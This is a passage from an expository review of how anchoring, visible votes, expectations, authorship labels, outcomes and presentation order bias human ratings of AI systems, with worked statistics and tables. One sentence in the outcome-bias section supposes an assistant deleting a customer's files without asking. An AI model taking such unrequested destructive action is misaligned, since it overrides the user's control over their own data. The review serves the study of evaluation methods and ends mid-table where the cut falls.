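| Coherence | One screen | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| Readability | Successive screens | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| Coherence | Successive screens | 0.151 | 0.727 |

Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly for readability on successive screens. The groups contained only 18 to 22 people, so a few unusual raters could have changed any of these figures. That may well have happened in the last row, which shows the largest rise, from a strangely low 0.151 to 0.727. Workers who also had no reference but saw both questions together reached 0.76 on the same question. Within the group that scored 0.151, agreement was 0.46 among the eleven people who had never evaluated conversations before and −0.88 among the seven who had. The reference may therefore have helped much less than the rise suggests.

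The rise for readability on one screen, from 0.74 to 0.921, is harder to dismiss. If the coefficients measure the reliability of the whole group's average rating, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that going from 18 raters to 22 would raise the coefficient only to about 0.78.

Santhanam and colleagues interpret the higher ratings and higher agreement as signs of anchoring, but they call the study exploratory. They also point out that they always showed the number and the reference reply together, so they can't tell which had the effect. The free scale is another problem, because workers without a reference had to invent their own, and a rating of 59 has no agreed meaning on a scale with no fixed top. Ratings could have moved closer to 100, and closer to each other, simply because the reference gave workers a common scale. A cleaner test would give everyone the same fixed scale and vary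 only the number shown.

### Error marks that an AI made first

An AI can influence ratings without suggesting a score. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) studied professional translators who rated English-to-German translations, nearly all produced by machine translation systems. In the ordinary procedure, a translator marks the errors in a passage and then scores it from 0 to 100. In the assisted procedure, a tool based on GPT-4 had already highlighted suspected errors, and translators could delete, change or add marks before scoring.

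Passages had an average of 0.45 marked errors without the tool's help and 1.63 with it, close to the 1.51 that the tool had proposed. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7 with the tool, and the correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. When some translators repeated their work two months later, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.49 with the tool and 0.22 without it.

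Zouhar and colleagues see this as an improvement, because the marks draw every translator's attention to the same possible errors before the scoring. They calculated that about 2,000 assisted ratings would give as stable a ranking of the translation systems as 2,500 ordinary ratings. The improvement is real if the marks are right, but the researchers deliberately chose a tool that marks too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark takes less time than finding a missed error. Translators who leave the same doubtful mark in place will all give a lower score, and their agreement will rise whether or not the passage deserved that score.

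The marks may also have favoured one translation system. Both the assisted translators and the marking tool by itself ranked a GPT-4 system first. That system may have been the best, but it used the same underlying model as the tool, and Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias towards related systems. They advise against the procedure when researchers want to use the ratings to test automatic measures of quality, because one such measure has already influenced the ratings.

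### A model that helps to write its own answer key

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with human labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, examined what happens when people see the model's labels before giving their own. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods and hired 410 crowd workers. The workers labelled excerpts from community conversations, mainly 200 about health and vaccination in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, and did not rate AI behaviour.

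Five workers read each excerpt and chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, shown as plain text, as text that named an AI as the source, or already highlighted in the form. A control group saw no suggestions.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose on average 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for an excerpt. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, whether or not the workers knew that an AI had proposed the labels. The form of the suggestions mattered more when the researchers required all five workers to agree. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

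Workers took longer with GPT-4's labels (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without help (54 seconds), although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the labels were. The assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed questions that tested basic understanding about as often as the control group.

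Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority decisions as the answer key for GPT-4. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's key and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the whole improvement came from the change of key. Llama 3.1's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers repeated the test with that model and its own suggestions.

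The suggestions could also have changed what a public health team concluded from the conversations. In the control group's key, only 4 of the 200 excerpts showed someone basing a vaccination decision on data. When workers had seen GPT-4's labels, the count was 19, and data tied for second most common personal motive for vaccination.

The suggestions may have reminded workers of labels they would otherwise have overlooked, which would be easy to do with 20 labels to consider. Unaided workers agreed with each other only weakly or moderately, so their majority decisions are not a perfect key either. The experiment had no independent set of correct labels, so it shows that GPT-4 changed the key, but not whether the change made it worse.

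An older experiment on grammar did check the quality of the labels. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students labelled how the words in 360 sentences relate to one another, producing three answer keys. For one key, a student corrected another student's labels. For the other two, students corrected the output of Turbo and RBG, two parsers (programs that analyse grammar). The students didn't know where the labels they corrected came from. The table shows the percentage of words that each parser analysed correctly according to each key.

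| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored almost the same on the answer key that started from a student's labels, and each beat the other on the key that started from its own output. Each also scored higher on the key that started from the other parser's output than on the student's key, because the parsers made some of the same choices, which the students then left unchanged.

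For each disagreement between the keys, a student who had not worked on that sentence judged which version was better. These judges preferred the key based on human labels in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. They preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases where a student had approved a label that only one of the parsers had proposed, and in 52% to 58% of cases where both parsers had proposed it.

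These results fit anchoring better than sensible use of information. The students had months of training and had to explicitly approve each word's labels, yet they let through labels that their colleagues usually judged to be worse. A more accurate parser would have harmed the labels less, but it would still have had an unfair advantage when scored against an answer key that started from its own output.

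The obvious safeguard is to collect people's judgements before they see the AI's. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls this a safe way to remove anchoring, but objects that it leaves the expert without support. It proposes instead that experts write down what information a good answer must contain, and that the AI only check whether an answer contains it.

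### Other people's votes

Raters may also see what other people thought. The best evidence on how this affects them comes from ratings of news and online comments, so applying it to AI systems is an extrapolation. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news website whose users could vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Aral explained there that without such an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a comment has a high score because it is good or because early votes attracted more votes.

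Positive manipulation made later users 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Negative manipulation had no matching effect, because users tended to correct it. The simple formula for anchoring predicts a pull in both directions, so it can't fully explain these results.

Some of the effect also came from turnout. Manipulated comments attracted more voters, and people on the site were more inclined to vote up than down. In a paid rating experiment, everyone rates the answers they receive, so this part of the effect would disappear. The dependence on early votes that Taylor described in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) could remain. Two equally good answers could end up with different scores because the first person to rate one of them happened to be generous.

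Real votes, unlike those that an experimenter inserts, carry information about quality. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) reports experiments in which people recommended stories and could see each story's real vote count. They favoured stories that already had many votes, and popular stories gained many more votes than their appeal and position on the page could explain. But showing the votes did not significantly change the correlation between votes and the stories' underlying appeal, and people needed fewer clicks and votes to reach that correlation.

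Visible votes may therefore preserve a ranking but exaggerate the differences in score. Showing the votes might do little harm if a team only wants to know which of ten chatbot answers people like best, but the team should hide them if it wants to know how much better the winner is.

Earlier studies cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a paper on crowd-sourced moderation, found that people who see early feedback may follow it and so make correlated errors, which averaging over more raters does not remove.

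### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

The true-score model shows how large this problem can be. Take the earlier example, in which true values and raters' errors each have a variance of 0.5 and one rating has a reliability of 0.5. Now give every answer a random score with a variance of 0.5, show the same score to all the raters, and suppose that they give it half the weight (w = 0.5). Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so:

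variance that raters share = 0.5 / 4 (true values) + 0.5 / 4 (random scores) = 0.25

error variance = 0.5 / 4 = 0.125

apparent reliability = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) = 0.67

The random scores raise apparent reliability from 0.50 to 0.67, although they give the raters no information. The correlation between a single rating and the true value falls from 0.71 to 0.58. Adding more raters won't fix this, because the average of a very large number of independent raters would correlate almost perfectly with the true values, but if the raters see the random scores, that correlation can't exceed 0.71.

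If the visible scores had been exactly right, apparent reliability would have risen to 0.80 and the correlation of one rating with the true value to 0.89. Agreement rises in both cases, so a company can't tell from higher agreement whether its raters have become more accurate or merely copied the same number. Schroeder and colleagues similarly warn that people who see the same suggested labels will agree more, and that researchers can welcome this only if they have reason to think the suggestions are more correct than human judgement.

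Researchers can get the missing evidence by deliberately planting errors, such as wrong scores, wrong labels or other flaws, to see what raters do when agreeing with the AI would be a mistake. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors in a study of teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In the first round they saw no AI scores. In the second they saw a score and an explanation from an AI judge, recorded from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The experts were mainly rating videos, but their agreement scores are ratings of an AI's output.

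The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones, at least two points away from the originals. The analysis used 26 of these planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh, all of which a viewer could check against the video. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' agreement with one another rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. Their average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. They were fairly alert to the planted errors, giving them an average agreement of 2.73, compared with 3.85 for correct scores. There was a 77% chance that an expert would agree less with a planted error than with a correct score, compared with 50% for guessing.

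Yet they missed more than half of the errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, they caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, or 44% overall. They also rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, 55% of those that were four points off compared with 29% of those that were two points off.

When the experts missed an error in the AI's score, they usually did not copy it into their own rating. They revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was false, and 17% where it was correct. According to the paper, 17% of the revisions in response to false scores moved towards the false score and away from the reference, which would be about 11 ratings out of 312.

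The order of the rounds may explain much of this reluctance. The blind round always came first, and someone who has already given a video a 4 has a reason to stick to it. A rater who sees the AI's score before forming an opinion might follow it much more often. The fixed order also makes the gains in accuracy and agreement hard to interpret, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have produced some of the improvement. One researcher had also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. With reference scores based only on the blind ratings, the improvement in accuracy shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

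Raters who never see the AI's opinion can miss errors that it would have pointed out. One of the videos placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of cell division, but it happens before division begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation in the blind round, while the AI judge flagged the mistake.

A missed error does not by itself show that the AI influenced the rater. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowd workers check whether an AI had correctly read greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. The researchers had written all the supposed AI answers themselves. Workers caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules about which figures count.

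The low figure could reflect deference to the AI or the difficulty of the task, and the experiment can't separate the two because every worker saw an AI answer. The AI's answer for one table was correct for a technical reason, but only 21% of the workers accepted it. Those who rejected it can't have been deferring to the AI, so many of them had probably not understood the rules. The experiment does show that workers who thought well of AI let more errors through, and that those who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected an answer rejected fewer.

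To measure the AI's influence, researchers need to compare ratings of the same planted errors made with and without it. Zouhar and colleagues did this by damaging some of the translations, for example by inserting a phrase about squirrels into a sentence about a meeting, and making sure that the AI left the damage unmarked. Translators working without AI marks marked 56% of the damaged phrases, and those working with them marked 71%. The AI's failure to mark the damage evidently did not make the translators overlook it.

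The translators' scores were less reassuring, because they scored the damaged version below the intact one 86% of the time without the AI but only 76% of the time with it. The planted nonsense about squirrels is also far easier to notice than a subtle mistranslation. The researchers planted only errors that the AI missed, so the test didn't measure how often translators accept a mark on a correct phrase. Ratings are more likely to go wrong in that way when a tool marks too much.

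A fuller test would assign raters at random to see the AI's scores or not, and would include false scores, some too high and some too low. Suppose the blind group rates an answer 3.0 on average, and the group shown a false score of 5 rates it 3.8. The false score is 2 points above the blind average and has raised the average rating by 0.8 points, so w is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. If w were close to zero for false scores and well above zero for correct ones, the raters would be checking the AI's scores before using them. If w were 0.4 for both, they would be giving the scores the same weight whether or not they were right.

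## When raters know the agent's reputation or the outcome

A rater can know a lot about an AI system without seeing a suggested score. She may have read that the system is its maker's best model, or that a machine wrote the text she is rating. She may also know the outcome, such as whether the route an assistant recommended got her to the airport on time.

An expectation effect occurs when people's beliefs about a system before they judge it change their ratings. Outcome bias occurs when knowing a result changes people's ratings, even though the result gives no information about the quality they are rating. Unlike anchoring, neither requires a number on the rating scale.

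High expectations could raise or lower a rating. A user who expects a brilliant assistant may read a vague answer charitably and rate it higher than if she had expected little, or she may be disappointed and rate it lower.

### A page of capability scores

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave people different descriptions of the same models. Each of 162 crowd workers in the United States used one of six language models, three GPT and three Claude. Beforehand, they read a page that gave the model's name, release year, scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with the rest of its family. The description was often false. Someone about to use GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5, for example.

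The researchers sorted each family into three tiers and randomly assigned 18 workers to each combination of true tier and shown tier, nine for each family.

| Model used | Page described bottom tier | Page described middle tier | Page described top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle tier | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Top tier | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

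Workers rated how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be, from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed, from 1 to 7. They then worked with it on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Afterwards they answered the same questions about the model they had used.

Before the tasks, the oversold group averaged 4.21 for usefulness and ease, compared with 3.96 for the undersold group (d = 0.43). For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 (d = 0.66). A third of each group had seen a middle-tier page, so the gap between people who saw a top-tier page and people who saw a bottom-tier page was probably larger.

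In the paper's description of the procedure, the first questionnaires come before the page of scores. If that was the real order, the page can't have caused the gap. But the page comes first in the abstract and the rest of the paper, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one for intelligence (p = 0.0009), so the order in the description is probably a mistake.

After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. Their results section doesn't give the size of the remaining gap or a statistical test of it, so it is hard to say how much of the page's effect remained.

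They also looked for what predicted the change in each worker's impression. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.5 means the change in impression is half a standard deviation higher when the predictor is one standard deviation higher.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the worker's output | −0.01 | 0.11 |
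| Rise in the worker's confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The coefficients for output quality were not statistically significant, but the other four were. The researchers ran a separate regression for each predictor, so squaring a coefficient gives the share of variation that the predictor explains. Met expectations explained 22% to 25% of the variation in the changes, and output quality explained at most about 1%.

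### How well the experiment supports its title

The initial gap in perceived intelligence is the most secure result. Its p-value was 0.0009. The paper does not correct for the number of tests, but three groups and two questionnaires allow six comparisons, and multiplying the p-value by six still gives only 0.005. The evidence for the gap in usefulness is weaker, with a p-value of 0.029 that would double to 0.058 if corrected for just the two questionnaires. Instead of correcting, Morabito and colleagues rely on finding the same pattern in both questionnaires. But the same people filled in both at one sitting, so a chance difference between the groups could easily appear in both.

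The evidence that expectations last is less convincing. The more the page overstated a model, the more its ratings fell, and the more the page understated it, the more they rose. This would happen even if the page's effect disappeared. Suppose both groups had finished with an average intelligence rating of 5.1. The oversold group would have fallen by 0.36 and the undersold group would have risen by 0.31, leaving no gap. The pattern in the changes is therefore evidence that expectations fade. To show that they last, the researchers would need to compare the final ratings.

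Change scores are also prone to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A worker who rated a model's intelligence 7 partly by chance would probably rate it lower the next time, even if her opinion hadn't changed. If chance contributed to the initial gap between the groups, that part of the gap would tend to shrink too.

The groups also used different models. Of the 54 oversold workers, 36 used a bottom-tier model and none used a top-tier one, while the undersold group had the reverse. Some of the fall in the oversold group's ratings may therefore have been a fair judgement of weaker models. Any remaining gap would be more impressive, because the oversold group would still be rating worse models higher. The cleanest comparison would be between the final ratings of workers who used a middle-tier model, but only 18 of them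 saw each page.

The link between met expectations and changed impressions is partly built into the questions. A worker who says that the model fell short of her expectations has nearly said that her opinion of it went down. Morabito and colleagues respond that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales, but she still answers both by comparing the model with what she had expected. The measure of output quality was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Even perfect scores might not have predicted the changes in impression well, because a strong, accurately described model can produce excellent work and leave the user's high opinion unchanged.

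The experiment is evidence that a short description can noticeably change what people think of a model before they use it, and perhaps for a while afterwards. This is narrower than the subtitle's claim that user evaluations "Reflect Expectations More Than Performance".

The description also changed how people worked, though it had no detectable effect on the quality of what they produced. When inventing phrases, oversold workers sent more messages than undersold workers, and their messages were shorter. This difference was much weaker in the other tasks. Inventing phrases was the most open-ended task and always came last, so the stronger effect there may have come from the kind of task or from the time people had already spent with the model. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed order can't separate the two.

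They also warn companies that overselling a tool may reduce satisfaction later. Their account of the results doesn't clearly support this, because users who were oversold the tool apparently still had a higher opinion of their models at the end. Disappointment might lower that opinion over weeks of use, but the experiment covered only one session.

### The same work with a human or an AI label

Many people have a general opinion of AI work, so a label such as "AI-generated" can influence ratings as a reputation would. Researchers can measure the label's effect by changing it while keeping the work the same.

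Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two short passages better matched a particular style. There were 30 pairs, and both passages in a pair told the same story, one taken from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other written by GPT-4. One group saw no authorship labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped.

People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. A researcher who used only correct labels would have found no clear preference, rather than the small preference for the AI that people showed without labels.

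The labels alone account for the difference of 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels. However, some people may have been deferring to a famous author rather than responding to the words "human" and "AI", because the human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test using the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", with only language models as judges, and found a similar effect. In the main experiment, those models were more easily swayed than people, with a difference of 34.3 points.

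A poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery shows that a label can offset much of a real difference in ratings. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the data. People who were not told who wrote the poems rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human poems 4.18. In other groups, attributing the same poems to a named poet instead of an AI program raised ratings by 0.81 points. If the two effects add, correct labels would shrink the AI poems' lead from 1.12 points to about 0.3.

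People may still guess who wrote a poem when the label is hidden. In the group without information, people rated poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they thought were AI-written, after Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences between poems. Believing that a person wrote a poem may have raised its rating, or people may have assumed that the poems they liked were human-written. They identified the author correctly only 47% of the time, so their guesses could not have given the human-written poems the advantage that correct labels would.

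The effect of a label also depends on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues that used only human-written Airbnb profiles. An AI label reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The same paper notes that experiments using only human-made items can measure the effect of the label but not that of the true source. Haverals and Martin could measure both because they had passages from each source and swapped the labels.

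Disclosing the use of AI often lowers ratings, but not always. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosure reduced trust. But The Debrief reports a study in which 433 people rated the credibility of health posts, and an AI label lowered the ratings of accurate posts and often raised those of false ones. Such a label would make raters worse at telling true posts from false ones, and this might not show in an overall average.

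Labels can also affect one measure but not another. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,500 people who read policy messages written by AI. The labels changed people's beliefs about who wrote the messages, but may not have changed how persuasive they were.

*The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with a virtual character. 160 people judged from the character's eye movements whether it wanted an object. They believed that the movements came from human data in one block of trials and from an AI in the other. This belief had no significant overall effect on their judgements (p = 0.30). The paper emphasises an effect in ambiguous cases, but the differences there were under two percentage points and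 not individually significant. In their subjective ratings, however, participants generally preferred the character when they thought its movements came from a human. A specific question about what an agent did may therefore be less sensitive to its reputation than a general question about how much people like it.

### A robot and its users' own mistakes

Outcome bias is easiest to see when the better decision has the worse result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to survey questions, includes a repeat of a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. Participants rated a human doctor's decision to operate on a heart patient from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The decision averaged 1.66 when the operation kills 8% of patients but this patient lived, and 0.88 when it kills only 2% but this patient died.

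Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, looked for a similar bias in ratings of a robot. They reanalysed two online experiments in which players searched possibly dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and reported whether it was safe, and the player then decided whether to put on protective gear. Players died in the game if they entered a dangerous building without the gear, but they also had an incentive to be quick.

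The robot's advice, including its mistakes, followed a fixed script. Players with the same version of the robot therefore received the same advice, and their results differed only because they followed it at different times. Afterwards they rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity by scoring their agreement with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare" from 1 to 7.

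Gurney and colleagues fitted this regression for each trait:

rating = constant + b × share of correct choices + c × share of advice followed + effect of the robot's version + error

If players judged only the robot's behaviour, b should be close to zero. The table gives the estimates of b, with standard errors in brackets.

| Trait | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3.016 (1.262) | 4.522 (1.640) |
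| Integrity | 1.913 (0.894) | −0.707 (1.605) |
| Ability | 0.122 (1.453) | 3.034 (1.377) |

A b of 3.016 means that going from no correct choices to all correct would raise the rating by about three points. One more correct choice went with a rise of 0.13 points in the first experiment, which had 24 buildings (3.016 / 24), and 0.10 points in the second, which had 45. For benevolence in the first experiment, a rough 95% interval (two standard errors either side) runs from about 0.5 to 5.5. The effect is probably above zero, but its size is very uncertain.

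Only the benevolence result was clear in both experiments. Players who chose better also rated the robot's integrity higher in the first experiment but not in the second. For ability, the first experiment found no effect, but only 78 players answered all the ability questions, compared with 199 for the other traits. An effect about as large as the one for benevolence remains possible (rough interval −2.8 to 3.0). The second experiment had 159 players and a positive estimate for ability, but adding the players' choices did not significantly improve the model as a whole (p = 0.079).

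The main weakness is that nobody randomised the players' choices. If two players follow the robot's advice equally often and one makes more correct choices, that player must be better at telling its good advice from bad. She may be more attentive or understand its explanations better, and she may like the robot for those reasons. Her good results would then accompany a high rating without causing it.

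The estimates for following advice give another reason for caution. In the second experiment, the coefficient on following advice, c, was −5.211 for benevolence. Suppose one player followed the advice ten percentage points more often than another and, as a result, made ten percentage points more correct choices. The regression predicts that the benevolence rating she gave would be 0.45 points higher for the correct choices and 0.52 points lower for following the advice, so the two players' ratings would be about the same. If success by itself made people more generous, her rating should have been higher.

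Gurney and colleagues suggest that players' moods affected their ratings, but say that their data can't identify the cause. They propose an experiment in which everyone performs about equally well and the researchers change people's moods separately. Researchers could also assign the outcome at random.

### An AI manager that gave out awards at random

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, randomised who won a bonus in two experiments with a total of 2,505 people. Participants solved a visual puzzle in a group, expecting an AI manager to choose the best player for the £0.50 bonus. After the choice, they rated the manager on six qualities, including fairness, competence and trustworthiness.

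In the first experiment, the researchers also varied a short description of the manager, presenting it as either confident and capable or hesitant, and as male, female or of no stated gender. Winning the award had the largest effect, explaining between 4.6% and 7.5% of the variation in each rating that the other factors did not explain. The manager's described competence explained at most 1.4%, and its gender had no significant effect.

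The award also seemed to change which differences between managers affected the ratings. People who didn't win rated the capable-sounding manager higher on all six qualities, while winners rated it higher only on leadership. The second experiment replaced the descriptions with computer-generated faces. Winners rated managers whose faces they saw as feminine more competent and trustworthy than those with masculine faces. Among people who didn't win, no such difference was significant, although the one for competence came close (p = 0.056).

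There is only weak evidence that the outcome changed how much the description mattered. In the first experiment, a researcher who tested only winners might conclude that the description hardly mattered, while one who tested only losers might conclude that it did matter. But Han and colleagues analysed winners and losers separately, and no test of whether a difference depended on the outcome was significant in either experiment. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if it is the same size in both. The first experiment also had about twice as many losers as winners, which made small effects easier to detect among the losers.

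The effect of winning itself is well supported, because winners were chosen at random. The reaction may have been rational, since participants thought that the manager had judged their play, and a good player who lost had some reason to doubt its competence. But the award contained no information about the manager. A company that compared two equally good AI managers by their users' ratings would probably prefer whichever one gave out more awards.

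### When to hide the outcome

Outcomes are often good evidence of competence. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations succeed 80% of the time and a poor adviser's 60%, and a rater initially thinks she is equally likely to have either. After one success, the probability that she has the good adviser rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. After one failure, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. She should therefore change her rating somewhat after a single result, and it would be a mistake to ignore a long series of failures.

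This reasoning works only if the adviser's quality affects the chance of success. In the robot experiments, it couldn't explain different ratings of the same version, because every player had the same script. Gurney and colleagues note that if better outcomes had come from a better robot, a perfectly rational player would also have rated it higher.

Raters should usually see the outcome when they are judging the outcome itself. Someone who rates a coding assistant needs to know whether the program runs, and hiding this would make the rating less valid. Researchers should hide the outcome when raters are judging whether the assistant acted well on the information it had. If an assistant deletes a customer's files without asking and a backup happens to exist, the harmless result could lead a rater to overlook a dangerous action. Researchers can avoid this by ending the transcript at the decision.

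A company that wants to know both how well an assistant decides and how well things turn out can ask one group of raters to judge the decision without seeing the outcome and another to judge the whole episode. If the same people do both, they should judge the decision first, although they may then be reluctant to change their minds. If researchers can't hide the outcome, as with users who lived through it, they can record it and compare ratings among people who had similar outcomes.

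Outcomes are an especially poor guide to an agent's performance when several agents share the work. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Results depended mainly on the timing of the defence, but after a bad game, players often kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attacks. The study analysed choices, not ratings, and did not randomise the outcomes. If users assign blame in the same way when they rate agents, they may give one agent a low score for the other's mistake.

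## The order in which raters meet the conditions

In a within-subject design, raters bring their experience of one AI agent to the next. If forty raters all see version A of an assistant first and version B second, a difference in their scores could come from the versions or from the order.

### Position, contrast, assimilation and carry-over

A position effect depends only on when a rater meets an agent. Practice can raise later scores, fatigue can lower them, and novelty can raise the first ones. In *Dancing with REEM-C* (2024), people danced with a humanoid robot that signalled its steps in different ways. After each trial they rated how comfortable they felt and how well they had known what step to take. The trial's place in the sequence affected their confidence about the steps more than the robot's signals did, but the signals had more effect on comfort. Practice is a likely reason,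 since people learn to follow a partner.

Time spent with a robot can also hide the difference that researchers want to measure. *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes two sessions with the robot iCub, which adapted to the person in only one of them. People's sense of closeness to the robot changed as they spent more time with it, but did not depend on whether it adapted. Almost half (46%) found the robot more interactive in the second session, although for half of that group it did not adapt in that session.

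Other order effects depend on which agent came before. Contrast pushes a rating away from the previous agent's, as when a decent answer looks poor after an excellent one. Assimilation pulls it towards the previous agent's, perhaps because a rater who has just given a 5 stays in a generous mood. Either effect may fade by the next agent, but lasting carry-over persists. For example, a chatbot that invents a source may make a rater suspicious of every other chatbot for the rest of the session.

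In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), 8 of 16 participants compared their second session with a robot to their first, using words such as "less" or "compared to". Their wording doesn't show that the comparison changed their scores.

We can put these influences into one equation:

rating = quality of the agent + effect of position + influence of earlier agents + rater severity + error

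### What counterbalancing removes

Counterbalancing means showing the conditions to different raters in different orders, so that position effects cancel on average. Suppose version A deserves a 3.0 and version B a 3.5, and raters take 0.4 points off whichever they see second.

| Order | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| B then A | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

A company that showed everyone A first would conclude that B was barely better. If half the raters see each order, the average difference is 0.5, which is correct.

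Now remove the position effect and let contrast push the second version 0.2 points further from the first.

| Order | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| B then A | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Both orders exaggerate the true difference of 0.5 by 0.2, so averaging them still gives 0.7. Because the two groups agree, the wrong answer looks more trustworthy. If assimilation of the same size occurred instead, both orders would show 0.3.

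A first-encounter analysis avoids the problem by using only each rater's first score. Raters who began with A gave it 3.0 and raters who began with B gave it 3.5, so the difference is 0.5 again. But this analysis discards half the ratings, and it compares different people, so differences in how harshly they rate no longer cancel out.

Using only each rater's first score greatly reduces precision. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each rater's two scores correlate at 0.5. With forty raters, the standard error of the difference is 0.16 if researchers use all the ratings and 0.32 if they use only the first ones. They would need 160 raters to reach 0.16 with first ratings alone.

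With few raters, the full comparison can therefore be more accurate despite its bias. If we combine its contrast error of 0.2 with chance error, the typical (root-mean-square) error with 40 raters is 0.25 for the full comparison and 0.32 for first encounters. With 160 raters, the figures are 0.22 and 0.16. The two methods are equally accurate at 75 raters, but this number depends on the strength of the contrast, which researchers rarely know.

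The contrast between conditions is sometimes worth keeping. Most people use one assistant at a time, so ratings of the first condition each rater meets are closer to their experience. But someone who tries two assistants before buying one will feel the contrast too, and a company that wants to predict her choice should include that effect in its ratings.

### Latin squares, random orders and breaks

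Full counterbalancing uses every possible order equally often. Two agents can be rated in only 2 orders, but four can be rated in 24 and five in 120, so the number of orders soon exceeds the number of raters.

A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are agents, and puts each agent in each position once. The simplest one for four agents rotates the list: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. This balances position, but B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders. If A is very poor, B will benefit from the contrast far more often than C or D.

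A better arrangement also balances which agent comes immediately before which:

| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
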